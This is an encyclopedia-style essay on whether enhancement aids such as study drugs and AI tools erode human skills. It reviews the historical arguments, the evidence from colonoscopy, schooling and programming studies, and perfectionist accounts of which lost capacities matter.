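# Deskilling, human enhancement and AI: whether augmenting people's capacities erodes skills, practices and human nature

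## What enhancement and deskilling are, and the argument that links them

Human enhancement is the use of drugs, genetic changes, devices or software to raise what healthy people can do. Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. Philosophers, sociologists, doctors and teachers have asked whether enhancement leads to deskilling and what other harm it may do. Critics argue that people who rely on such aids end up with weaker abilities of their own, with successes that have less value, or with shared activities that have become pointless. Defenders reply that skills have always come and gone, or that the gains outweigh the losses.

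Two students might use different aids for the same essay assignment. One takes modafinil, a medicine for the sleep disorder narcolepsy, and stays alert long enough to read the sources twice and redraft the argument. The other types the question into a chatbot and hands in the answer. Both may get a better mark than they would have without help, but only the first student has had much practice in reading, arguing and drafting.

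The example makes the drug look more effective than the evidence suggests. In *Neuroenhancement*, a survey of the field, Erler and Forlini (2020) found moderate evidence that modafinil helps healthy people and only weak evidence for methylphenidate, the other usual "study drug". They also cite a four-year study in which students who took prescription medicines to study better saw no rise in their grades, while those who abstained improved the most. It is also unclear how common the habit is. Estimates for North American students range from 2.5% to 55%, probably more because researchers define and count use differently than because students differ. The moral questions don't depend on these figures, though, because a more effective drug would raise all of them.

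### What counts as enhancement

Authors disagree about method. Some include education, meditation, coffee and exercise, while others keep the word for biomedical means such as drugs and brain stimulation. They also disagree about the starting point, since some include treatment of the sick. For the dispute over deskilling the useful definition is wide on method and narrow on the starting point: an enhancement is an intervention that raises a healthy person's capacities or performance beyond what treating an illness requires. Methylphenidate is a treatment in a patient with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and an enhancement in a healthy student before an exam. (Where health ends is a hard question in its own right, and Erler and Forlini leave it aside.)

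The Oxford researchers Bostrom and Sandberg, in *Cognitive Enhancement*, define cognitive enhancement very broadly, as anything that amplifies or extends the mind's core capacities by improving systems that process information, inside or outside the head. This includes schooling, and Bostrom (2006), in *Converging Cognitive Enhancements*, describes much of what children learn at school as "mental software". For example, a pupil who knows the rules of multiplication need not memorise an endless table. He cites an estimate that each year of schooling adds 2.7 IQ points. The definition also includes computers and the internet. Bostrom says these have done far more for human thinking than drugs, which tend to raise test scores by a modest 10 to 20%.

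Voinea, Vică and Mihailov (2020) reject this extension. They argue that the internet does not enhance cognition, because unlimited access to information does not by itself make anyone think better. In *Cognitive Enhancement and Personal Identity*, by contrast, Mordacci (2014) finds no morally relevant difference between education, drugs and implanted or external devices as such.

Under the wide definition, a critic cannot object to enhancement in general without also objecting to schools, and so has to say what is wrong with a particular aid. The definition also means that an aid can enhance and deskill at once. The student writes a better essay with the chatbot than without it, but may get worse each year at writing alone.

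### Deskilling, never-skilling and upskilling

*AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the medical literature, defines deskilling as the decline of a person's existing skills because they practise them less. It separates this from upskilling inhibition, where an aid takes away a trainee's opportunities to learn. Most writers now call the result never-skilling, the failure to acquire a skill because an aid was in use when the person would have been learning it. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) gives the example of a junior doctor who sees many good lists of possible diagnoses but never learns to make one, because software always produces the first list.

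An experienced doctor whose skills have faded still knows what a sound diagnosis looks like and may notice when the software is wrong, whereas a doctor who never learned has nothing to check it against. Never-skilling is also harder to detect. There is no earlier test score to compare with, so researchers need a comparison group that learned without the aid.

Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, add mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a flawed competence that looks like real learning. They describe upskilling, or gaining skill, in three steps. The learner takes on a task with the right amount of help, builds up knowledge of it, and then needs less help with it. An aid that stops this process at the first step can seem helpful for years while the learner gains no skill.

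A trade can also lose a skill without any of its workers forgetting it. In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, Appiah retells the sociologist Richard Sennett's study of a Boston bakery. In the 1970s the bakers were Greek men who judged the bread by eye and nose. By the 1990s their successors were tapping icons on a screen, and knew that they were not really bakers. The older bakers may have kept their skill, but the bakery no longer needed people who had it.

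### Replacing tools and strengthening aids

The two students differ in who does the work. A replacing tool does part of the task, so the person practises it less, whereas a strengthening aid raises the person's own capacity to do it. Only a replacing tool directly causes lack of practice, so the ordinary "use it or lose it" argument applies to the chatbot but not to the modafinil.

The mathematical biologist David Krakauer draws a related distinction between competitive and complementary "cognitive artifacts", meaning tools for thinking. The calculator is the stock example of a competitive artifact, and the abacus of a complementary one. In an essay for the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, John Danaher explains that people who have mastered the abacus can work an imaginary one in their heads with similar skill, whereas nobody who has used a calculator for years can reproduce its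 workings mentally. Satellite navigation is also competitive, and users' own sense of direction wastes away as they rely on it, according to the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts*.

The two distinctions classify drugs differently. Krakauer's depends on what remains when the tool is gone, and a pill's effect is gone by the next day. The distinction between replacing and strengthening depends on who does the task while the aid is at work, and a student who has taken a pill is clearly still doing the task.

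Strengthening aids can also do harm in ways that don't involve disuse. Some harms are biological side effects. Bostrom reports that mice that scientists altered to remember better also became more sensitive to certain kinds of pain. Other harms are social or ethical. Philosophers define an achievement as a result that a person brings about competently through a difficult process, so a drug that makes the process easy may make the result less of an achievement even though the skill is intact. Drugs may also change a practice, which is a shared, rule-governed activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess, medicine or scholarship. If most members of a chess club play on stimulants, each may play better than before, but the club may become a different sort of place.

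Many aids strengthen one skill while replacing the exercise of another. Some users of study drugs told researchers that the drugs helped partly by giving them motivation and energy. For them, the drug strengthens attention but also replaces the effort of making themselves sit down to work, which people also learn by doing. The mixture is more obvious with AI. In Tsim and colleagues' task-by-task classification, the same system substitutes for the learner on one task and supports the learner's own reasoning on another. Boyd, in *Offloading Ourselves*, compares AI to an electric bicycle, which can take a rider farther or let the rider coast.

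It isn't always easy to tell whether a tool is enhancing or deskilling the person who uses it. Teachers who forbid AI drafts often allow AI outlines and summaries because they consider them harmless. Anastasia Berg, a humanities professor, argues in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that these do the most damage to developing minds, because people learn to use language, and with it to think, through long practice with human writing. If Berg is right, a student who uses an AI outline skips the part of the work they most needed to do.

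### The argument in four premises

Most objections to enhancement on grounds of erosion fit one pattern. Of some aid, the critic claims that:

1. Wide use of the aid makes people lose, or never gain, some capacity, or makes a practice decay.
2. What is lost has a value that better output does not replace.
3. The gains from the aid do not outweigh the loss.
4. Restriction would prevent the loss, at an acceptable cost and legitimately.

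Therefore society should restrict the aid. Restriction means any rule that limits use, from an outright ban to a requirement to practise occasionally without the aid. All four premises must be true of the same aid and the same loss, but in popular versions of the argument, the evidence of decline often comes from one skill, such as mental arithmetic, while the claim about what is at stake concerns another, such as moral judgment.

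Those who reject the claim that aids erode skill think that aids mostly redistribute skill or build it. Natali and colleagues report that optimists about medical AI compare it to the stethoscope, which made doctors better at examining patients. A more guarded view is that the effect depends on design. A researcher interviewed by JMIR, a journal of digital medicine, sees skills fall where AI replaces mental effort and sees signs that they rise where AI demands it. On this view, the premise that aids erode skill holds for only some uses of AI.

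Others accept that skills are lost but deny that it matters. Autor (2024), a labour economist, observes that expertise is always changing. Shoeing horses, setting type and trapping animals for fur once paid well, while software engineering and oncology did not exist until new technology or social change created a need for them. This is good evidence about what the market will pay for, but it does not settle whether a skill had value that its price never reflected. Critics therefore tend to base their case on core capacities rather than the skills of one trade. These capacities are general human powers such as reasoning, creating, caring for others and exerting one's will. Appiah, who regards most deskilling as benign, makes an exception for the loss of judgment, imagination and empathy, which he calls "constitutive de-skilling" because these capacities make us the people we are.

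Advocates of enhancement usually dispute the third premise. The philosopher Julian Savulescu has argued that we are morally obliged to enhance human cognition, and Bostrom and Sandberg hold that a good memory or a creative mind is normally valuable in its own right, as IAI's *The hidden risks of Neuralink* recounts. Bostrom and Sandberg's view supports aids that strengthen a capacity better than it supports tools that replace one. If a good memory is valuable in its own right, then someone left with a poor memory by a device has lost something valuable, however well the device stores information.

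Opponents of the premise about restriction, some of whom share the critics' regrets, doubt that rules would work or think adults are entitled to decide for themselves what to let go. Bostrom points out that sage and even chewing gum appear to affect memory, which makes controlling memory-enhancing substances look hopeless. Milder rules are easier to defend. For example, the United States Naval Academy brought back basic training in navigation by the stars because it worried that an enemy might jam satellite signals, and it did so without taking satellite navigation away from anyone.

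### From the *Phaedrus* to the chatbot

The oldest well-known version of the argument is about writing. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, from the fourth century BCE, Socrates tells how the Egyptian god Theuth offered King Thamus writing as an aid to memory and wisdom. Thamus replied that it would make people forgetful, because they would rely on written marks and stop exercising their memories. He called it an elixir "not of memory, but of reminding", and said its users would seem wise without being wise. Socrates adds that a written text cannot answer questions or defend itself when a reader misunderstands it.

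Thamus asserts the first two premises, that people will lose a capacity and that a semblance of wisdom is no substitute for it. Neither he nor Socrates proposes banning writing. Socrates even allows that a wise man will write for amusement and to store up reminders for a forgetful old age. Appiah thinks Thamus's prediction was partly right, since bards no longer know epics by heart. But writing also made jurisprudence, reliable history and science possible, and Thamus did not weigh these benefits against the loss.

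In the industrial age, the worry moved from memory to work. Adam Smith warned in 1776 that a man who spends his life on a few simple operations loses the habit of exerting his understanding. Braverman (1974), a former coppersmith, gave the fullest statement of the worry two centuries later in *Labor and Monopoly Capital*, which made deskilling a central topic in the sociology of work. His main example is Frederick Taylor, the engineer who founded "scientific management". A machinist of the 1880s decided for himself how to cut a piece of metal. Taylor counted twelve variables in that decision, including the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut and the speed of the machine. Over twenty-six years he ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests and reduced the results to a special slide rule. From then on, the machinists followed instructions. Braverman calls this the separation of conception from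 execution, in which managers do the thinking and workers carry it out. Taylor said openly that he wanted to run the machines with men "of smaller calibre and attainments, and who are therefore cheaper".

In this episode a planning office, not a machine, took over the machinist's judgment. Braverman argues that deskilling comes from the way owners organise work to control it and lower its cost, and that new machinery is only one means to that end. If he is right, the same tool could leave skills intact in a workplace with other aims, and a rule about tools might not address the cause. Newport's *Be Wary of Digital Deskilling* has since applied this analysis to programmers who supervise teams of AI coding agents.

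Braverman's critics said he neglected reskilling, the growth of new skills in place of old ones. Their best evidence includes the pulp mills that the social psychologist Shoshana Zuboff studied in the 1980s. Operators who had judged pulp by touch moved to a control room, where some complained of losing the feel of the job and others found that thinking ahead had become part of it. Braverman granted that some workers rise into planning and supervision while an industry is growing, but he held that their rise hides a long decline in the skill of the working class as a whole, so he and his critics were partly counting different people.

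A separate dispute over using drugs and genetic changes to enhance people developed from about 2000. Leon Kass, who led the US President's Council on Bioethics, defended gut feelings of repugnance as a starting point for moral thought. The philosophers Michael Sandel and Jürgen Habermas opposed genetic enhancement because they thought people should accept certain limits. The dispute was about effort, authenticity and human nature. Lack of practice played little part, as one would expect when the aids mostly strengthen people's abilities. Bostrom complained in 2006 that research on amplifying intelligence with computers, dating back to the early 1960s, had almost no contact with the ethical debate, because that debate took place within bioethics.

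Chatbots ended the separation. Psychologists already used the term cognitive offloading for relying on outside supports to reduce mental work. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note that fear of mental decline has regularly accompanied it, a famous example being Nicholas Carr's 2008 article "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" In 2026 the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, set up a Council on AI Ethics modelled on Kass's council. Boyd, who wrote its founding document, applies to AI the questions about human nature that Kass and Sandel had raised about biotechnology.

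Generative AI also challenges the usual reassurance about deskilling, which is that earlier tools tended to take over a narrow skill and leave people a broader one. When spreadsheets added up the columns, for example, accountants spent the time on tax strategy, but a chatbot will attempt the strategy as well. Appiah replies that skill then moves from producing work to appraising it, as when programmers write less code and check more. He acknowledges, however, that appraisal takes competence, and that "you can't become de-skilled if you were never skilled in the first place."

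## Whether people lose skill when tools do the work

The argument's first premise is that wide use of an aid makes people lose a capacity or never gain it. Researchers have tested this, though the evidence on AI is recent. There is fairly good evidence that learners tend to learn less when a machine gives them the answers. The evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have is much weaker.

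### How automation takes away practice

People keep a skill by using it and seeing the results. An operator who runs a chemical plant by hand sees how the temperature responds to each adjustment and gradually learns how the process behaves. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what happens when a computer takes over this work. Designers automate what they can, usually the routine cases, and leave the operator to watch the machine and step in when it fails. The operator then gets little practice but still has to handle the hardest cases. After years of watching, a former expert may respond to an alarm like a beginner. Bainbridge also pointed out that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

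*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) applies more than thirty years of research in this tradition to AI that writes text and code, partly to explain why some programmers get less done with an AI assistant than without one.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a review of what AI and people can each do, says the best-established evidence comes from aviation. It cites 2014 research by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots who relied on automation could still fly by hand but had become worse at keeping track of the situation, working out what had failed and deciding what to do next. Their minds also wandered more. Disuse therefore doesn't erode all skills equally, at least in pilots, whose practised movements held up better than their thinking. This gives some reason to worry about chatbots, which mostly take over thinking.

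*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news report for *Nature*, describes a clearer case of forgetting. The information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila and his team studied accountants who had used an automated accounting system without AI for more than a decade. When the accountants no longer had the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### Three effects that look alike

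Someone who does badly after losing a tool may be having only a short-term drop in performance. People who are used to help may pay less attention or give up sooner without it, and may recover within hours or days. Or the skill itself may have faded, so that the person stays worse until they retrain. This lasting decay is what most people mean by deskilling. In never-skilling, the person never learned the skill.

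Researchers cannot distinguish a short-term drop in performance from lasting decay of skill by testing people as soon as the tool is gone. To show decay, they have to test people before they start using the tool and again well after they stop. To show never-skilling, where people who learn with the tool never acquire the skill, they need a comparison group of unaided learners, preferably with random assignment.

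Making mistakes while using a tool is different from losing skill. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with 758 knowledge workers. On a problem the researchers chose because the AI handled it badly, people with AI were 19% less likely to reach the right answer than people without it. This shows that they trusted bad advice, but not that they had lost the ability to solve the problem alone.

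### Experienced doctors with and without AI

The best-known evidence that experts lose skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

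Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The software then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after it. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

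On days when the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients. This was a higher rate than on days without it, but no higher than before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because they compared it with the unaided work of doctors whom AI had already made less careful. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, Zhou (2025) replies that this is hard to support without checking how each trial was done. A less worrying possible explanation for the 25.3% rate is that the later patients simply had fewer adenomas to find. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, such software raised detection by about eight percentage points, yet it did not lift the Polish doctors above their old rate.

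There is good reason to suspect that the mix of patients changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national screening programme for most of the year, and the four centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The later patients who had unaided examinations were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex and still found an effect, but they could not adjust for factors they had not recorded, including, as Zhou notes, how long each doctor spent looking while withdrawing the camera. Doctors with much fuller lists may well have looked more quickly, whether or not they had ever used AI.

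The fall was also very uneven. Among the five female doctors the detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while among the fourteen men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. Rates fell most at the centres where they had been highest, and the researchers accept that unusually high figures tend to come down by themselves. The number of advanced adenomas per examination didn't change, which critics cited by Margondai and colleagues find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Rajiv Bhuta, a gastroenterologist in Philadelphia, told GI & Hepatology News that his own rate might vary by 8% or more by chance in so small a sample. This is a fair objection to the figures for any one doctor, but a weaker one to the pooled result. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, classes the Polish finding as a "signal", a label for results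 that rest on one study or on a design open to other explanations.

A Norwegian trial was better designed to detect lasting decay. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Neither the seven less experienced doctors nor the six experienced ones clearly gained or lost skill. Among the less experienced, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the before and after rates were almost the same once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Among the experienced, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% afterwards.

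Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The fall in the Polish doctors' performance may therefore have been an effect that ends when doctors stop using AI. An eye-tracking experiment fits this explanation: doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on, so they may have been getting into the habit of looking less.

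The Norwegian trial doesn't settle the question, though. The experienced doctors got no benefit from the software and may hardly have relied on it, in which case they had little chance to lose skill. The less experienced ones were still learning during their roughly two years in the trial, so ordinary progress could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial could easily have missed a small effect, but a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks less likely. In Poland, the odds of finding an adenoma fell by about 30%. Among the experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial, the odds of finding a polyp fell by an estimated 7%, with a confidence interval from a 24% fall to a 12% rise.

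Okumura and colleagues followed colonoscopies for three years after AI was introduced and found that unaided detection rates remained stable. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors may improve over three years for reasons unrelated to AI.

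### Learners who get the answers

Researchers can test never-skilling more rigorously because they can choose at random which learners get the tool. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a high school in Turkey. Their study first circulated as *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* and appeared in a journal in 2025. The experiment ran over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and a third with GPT Tutor. GPT Tutor used the same model but drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

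During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group, which had no chatbot, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. Everyone then sat an exam without help. The GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the textbook group, while the GPT Tutor group scored about the same as the textbook group. Practice scores were therefore a very poor guide to learning with either tool.

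Pupils with GPT Base learned less of the new material than their classmates but hadn't lost any mathematics they already knew, so this was never-skilling on a small scale. The experiment cannot show whether they caught up later in the year, or what several years of such practice would do.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found something similar in adults who already had a trade. They work with Anthropic, an AI company that sells coding assistants. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to do two programming tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them knew. All could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Some reports, including one by the software news site InfoQ (2026), call this "17% lower", but the gap is 17 percentage points, which makes the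 AI group's average about a quarter lower. The AI group took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference that Anthropic reports was not statistically significant.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging (finding out why code goes wrong). This weakens Appiah's reply that skill will move from producing work to appraising it, because engineers who let an AI write unfamiliar code may be worst at debugging, the skill they would need to check it.

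### A drop within fifteen minutes

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials of the effects of a single short session with AI, with 1,222 Americans recruited online. In the first, people worked through 15 problems with fractions. For the first 12, half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with the solutions, so they could get an answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the AI without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used the sidebar version got 57% right, against 74% for those who had worked alone. They also skipped 20% of the problems, against 11%. There was no penalty for a wrong answer, so the researchers treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

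Liu and colleagues point out a flaw in their trial. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, to exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all, but people in the AI group could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. The researchers kept 185 of the 191 people in the AI group but only 120 of the 163 in the group that worked alone, so the people left in that group may have been better at fractions to begin with.

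The second trial instead used a short test at the start. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six, with the AI group getting 71% right and the other group 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The six-point gap is the better estimate for fractions. In the third trial, which used reading questions from practice papers for an American college entrance exam, the AI group got 76% right and the other group 89%. The AI group skipped 8% of the questions, and the other group skipped 1%.

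People don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so the gap between the groups was not due to lasting decay. Part of it may be due to warming up, since the people without AI had just worked through a dozen similar problems on their own. Liu and colleagues also think that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so ordinary effort starts to feel like too much. Participants received the same pay however well they did, which gave them little reason to persist. A pupil in an exam or a doctor with a patient has more at stake and might not give up so readily.

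Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours. They cite one trial that suggests some effects last longer. Barcaui (2025) found that undergraduates who had done coursework with ChatGPT still performed worse later.

### Workers who kept what they learned

The main evidence in the other direction comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,172 customer-support agents for a large software company as it gradually gave them an AI assistant. During each customer chat, the assistant, built on GPT-3, suggested replies that the agent could use, change or ignore. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The less skilled and less experienced ones resolved 30% more, and agents with two months in the job did as well with AI as agents with more than six months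 did without it.

This shows only that people work faster with help. But during occasional outages, when the agents had to work without the AI, they were still more productive than before the company introduced it. They also did better than agents who had never had it, according to *The Economics of Generative AI*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. They seem to have learned something from the suggestions. Popular accounts, including Tsipursky's, credit this to inexperienced employees, but the researchers report in their own summary that the gains during outages were largest among agents who had used the AI more and followed it more closely.

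If reliance always eroded skill, those agents should have done worst. But the finding comes from one firm and one kind of work, and an outage shows only how agents perform just after losing AI, not how much they would remember after a year without it. There is also a small warning sign in that the suggestions made the most skilled agents' conversations slightly worse, yet these agents followed them more and more over time.

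### Why the results differ

The clearest difference is between tools that give answers and tools that give hints. Bastani and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for this, because they randomly assigned pupils to the chatbots. Other studies found a similar difference but let people choose how to use the AI. In Liu and colleagues' second trial, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly asked for answers got 65% right once the AI was gone. Those who asked for hints or explanations got 76% right, almost exactly the same as people who had never had AI. Among Shen and Tamkin's engineers, those who asked the assistant about concepts scored 65% or more in the quiz, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%.

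These comparisons may partly reflect differences between people who ask for hints and people who don't. In Liu and colleagues' trial, people who had the AI but didn't use it got 89% of the answers right, compared with 77% for people who had no AI. Ignoring the AI is unlikely to have improved their fractions, so the most motivated participants probably chose not to use it.

Whether people ask for answers also depends on how easy they are to get. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment in which people solved logic puzzles in three rounds and could ask for AI help in the second. They asked more often when help was easier to get, and those who asked did worse in the last round, when they had to work without it.

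The customer-support agents also got ready-made answers, but they learned from them. Tsipursky suggests this is because an agent has to decide whether a suggested reply fits, send it to a real customer and see how the customer reacts. A pupil who copies out a solution does none of this. No study has yet tested the idea by varying only the feedback. The measures also differ, because agents can reuse a good reply to a common complaint, whereas pupils taking a mathematics exam have to solve a problem they haven't seen.

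Experience matters, but not always in the same direction. Beginners had the most to gain from AI in the support centre and the Norwegian clinics, but they also have the most still to learn. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website where programmers train for contests, from 2018 to 2025. Nobody enforces a ban on AI there, so the researchers looked for signs of its use in each person's practice record. Users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this link did not appear among those on the team lists for two elite contests. The researchers suggest that contests without AI select for people who use it to practise better rather than to avoid practising. The data fit this explanation, but people who were already losing interest might also turn to AI and improve slowly.

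Most of the experiments are also short. Liu and colleagues' sessions lasted about a quarter of an hour, and Bastani's pupils had four lessons. The Polish study covered six months, and only the accountants had used their system for a decade. They are the clearest case of forgetting, but one group cannot show how common such forgetting is or how fast it sets in. Nobody has yet shown that AI is eroding learning across a whole population, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is slow to arrive. Experiments can measure whether people learn, but only in small groups. Usage records cover far more people, but they show what people do with AI, not what they could do without it.

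### Older tools and drugs

Research on earlier technology gives some reason to doubt that AI will erode people's skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two pooled analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that pupils who used calculators got better at calculation and problem-solving. This is a problem for Krakauer's distinction, which uses the calculator as the standard example of a tool that leaves its user with no lasting skill. Among older adults, people who use more technology have a lower risk of cognitive impairment, according to an analysis of 57 studies with more than 400,000 participants, although cognitive decline may also lead people to stop using computers. The evidence on satellite navigation fits the critics' view better. People who habitually relied on it had worse spatial memory, and their spatial memory declined faster over three years.

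Generative AI might affect skills differently than calculators did, because it can take over the broader skill as well as the narrow one. Margondai and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis with only limited support so far. The Turkish result is consistent with it, since the chatbot that gave pupils whole solutions did harm, while the one that left them to work out the solutions did not.

All of this evidence concerns tools that do the work for people, so none of it carries over to drugs, which don't. A drug might still leave people less able in another way, for instance if they came to rely on it to get started. To find out, researchers would have to give the drug to some learners and a placebo to others for several months, then stop both and test what each group could do. The four-year study of students' grades that Erler and Forlini cite doesn't show whether this happens, because the students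 chose whether to take drugs, and those who did may already have been struggling.

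## Which lost skills are a real loss

The accountants who forgot how to do routine tasks had clearly lost a skill, but that doesn't show the skill was worth keeping. The argument's second premise is that what people lose has a value that better output does not replace.

*No, AI won't deskill students*, a blog post by carlolc, argues that almost no lost skill is a real loss. Most adults can no longer confidently do long division on paper, but they have no use for it, so losing the skill does them no harm. carlolc applies the same reasoning to AI. If AI does a task well, students don't need the skill. If it does the task badly, students who can't catch its mistakes will get low marks, which gives them a reason to learn. carlolc allows two exceptions: habits that form most easily early in life, and jobs such as surgery and flying, where an emergency leaves no time to learn.

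The dilemma works only if people find out in time that they need the skill. carlolc admits that a student may find out too late, and blames lax marking. But the Turkish pupils' practice scores rose while their learning fell, so a learner may get no warning. A tool that is right 98 times in 100 may also be reliable enough that people stop practising, even though someone still has to check it.

carlolc also sets aside other reasons for valuing a skill, such as pleasure in doing something well or a tie to a craft, because the public worry is about abilities that people still need. That may be true of the public worry, but many philosophers who object to deskilling have these other reasons in mind.

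### Backup, checking and independence

A skill that a tool has taken over is still worth keeping for three main practical reasons: the tool may fail, someone may have to check its output, and its owner may withdraw it or raise the price.

The value of keeping a skill as a backup depends on how often the tool fails and how much harm a practised person could then prevent. Suppose a navigator needs 20 hours of practice a year to stay competent without satellites. That amounts to 20 hours of practice per failure if the satellite system fails once a year, and 1,000 hours if it fails once in fifty years. Even 1,000 hours may be worthwhile on a ship with 300 people aboard, but hardly for a driver who could stop and ask for directions.

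Keeping people in practice can also lower output. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), which studies how firms invest in workers' skills, points out that a worker who is worse than the AI at a task learns by doing it, but does it less well in the meantime. It cites a 2024 pooled analysis in which people working with AI often did worse than the better of the two working alone, especially when the AI was better than the person.

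Checking a tool's output helps only if people know something the tool doesn't. Appiah describes a study in which people and AI sorted pictures of similar birds and tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People were better than the AI at sorting the birds, and the two together did better than either alone. The AI was better at spotting fake reviews, and people made the results worse by overruling it too often. As AI improves, more tasks are likely to resemble spotting fake reviews.

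Some checking is needed so that people can explain decisions made with AI. A bank employee who signs a loan refusal owes the applicant an explanation, however accurate the software was. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that people should understand enough about the goals, reasons and alternatives behind AI-assisted work to answer to those it affects. On this account, difficulty has no value in itself, and AI should take over burdens that don't contribute to that understanding. This reason for checking still holds as AI becomes more accurate, but it applies only to work that someone has to answer for.

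Independence from a tool's owner also matters more as the tool gets better, because people rely on it more. It matters less if they can easily switch to a rival or run the tool on their own computer. Someone with only practical reasons for keeping skills should therefore expect fewer skills to be worth keeping over time.

### Capacities that are good to exercise

Even if an AI never failed and everyone owned a copy, many critics would still think that people who let it do all their thinking had lost something. The main theory that explains why is perfectionism, the view that developing and exercising core capacities is good in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007), perfectionists hold that some things are good for people whether or not people want or enjoy them. On this view, someone whose power to reason has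 wasted away is worse off even if they don't mind.

*Perfection and Success* (von Kriegstein 2024) divides perfectionism into the principle that it is good for people to develop and exercise the capacities central to human nature, an account of which capacities are central, and an account of what counts as developing and exercising them. For Thomas Hurka, the central capacities are those essential to human beings, including the power to form beliefs rationally. He thinks people exercise this power well by knowing many things that connect in complex ways. For Gwen Bradford, they are the capacities characteristic of human beings, including the will, which people exercise through intense effort. Richard Kraut's developmentalism is closely related, but he doesn't try to derive what is good for people from a neutral description of human nature.

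Since the value lies in exercising a capacity, a skill kept only as an unused backup adds little to someone's life. But perfectionists care about general capacities, not particular skills. Someone who gives up long division and takes up chess is still exercising reason, so a perfectionist can agree with carlolc about the calculator. People also don't all have to keep the same skills, because those with different talents may do best by developing different sides of human nature.

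The main difficulty is justifying the list of core capacities. The philosopher George Sher pointed out that perfectionists would be arguing in a circle if they said both that an activity is valuable because it exercises a fundamental capacity and that the capacity is fundamental because exercising it is valuable. But a test that doesn't appeal to value may let in the wrong capacities. Deceiving others is arguably as characteristic of humans as caring for them, but few people think that practising deceit makes a life better.

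Philosophers call this the wrong-properties objection, and Bradford (2017), in *Problems for Perfectionism*, argues that it fails. Dale Dorsey doubts that any theory of human nature, however convincing, would change our minds about what is good for us. If he is right, philosophers will adjust their account of human nature until it supports the values they already hold. Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, would drop human nature and start from valuable capacities, whether or not they are unique to humans. Perfectionists who do this must still explain what makes a capacity valuable.

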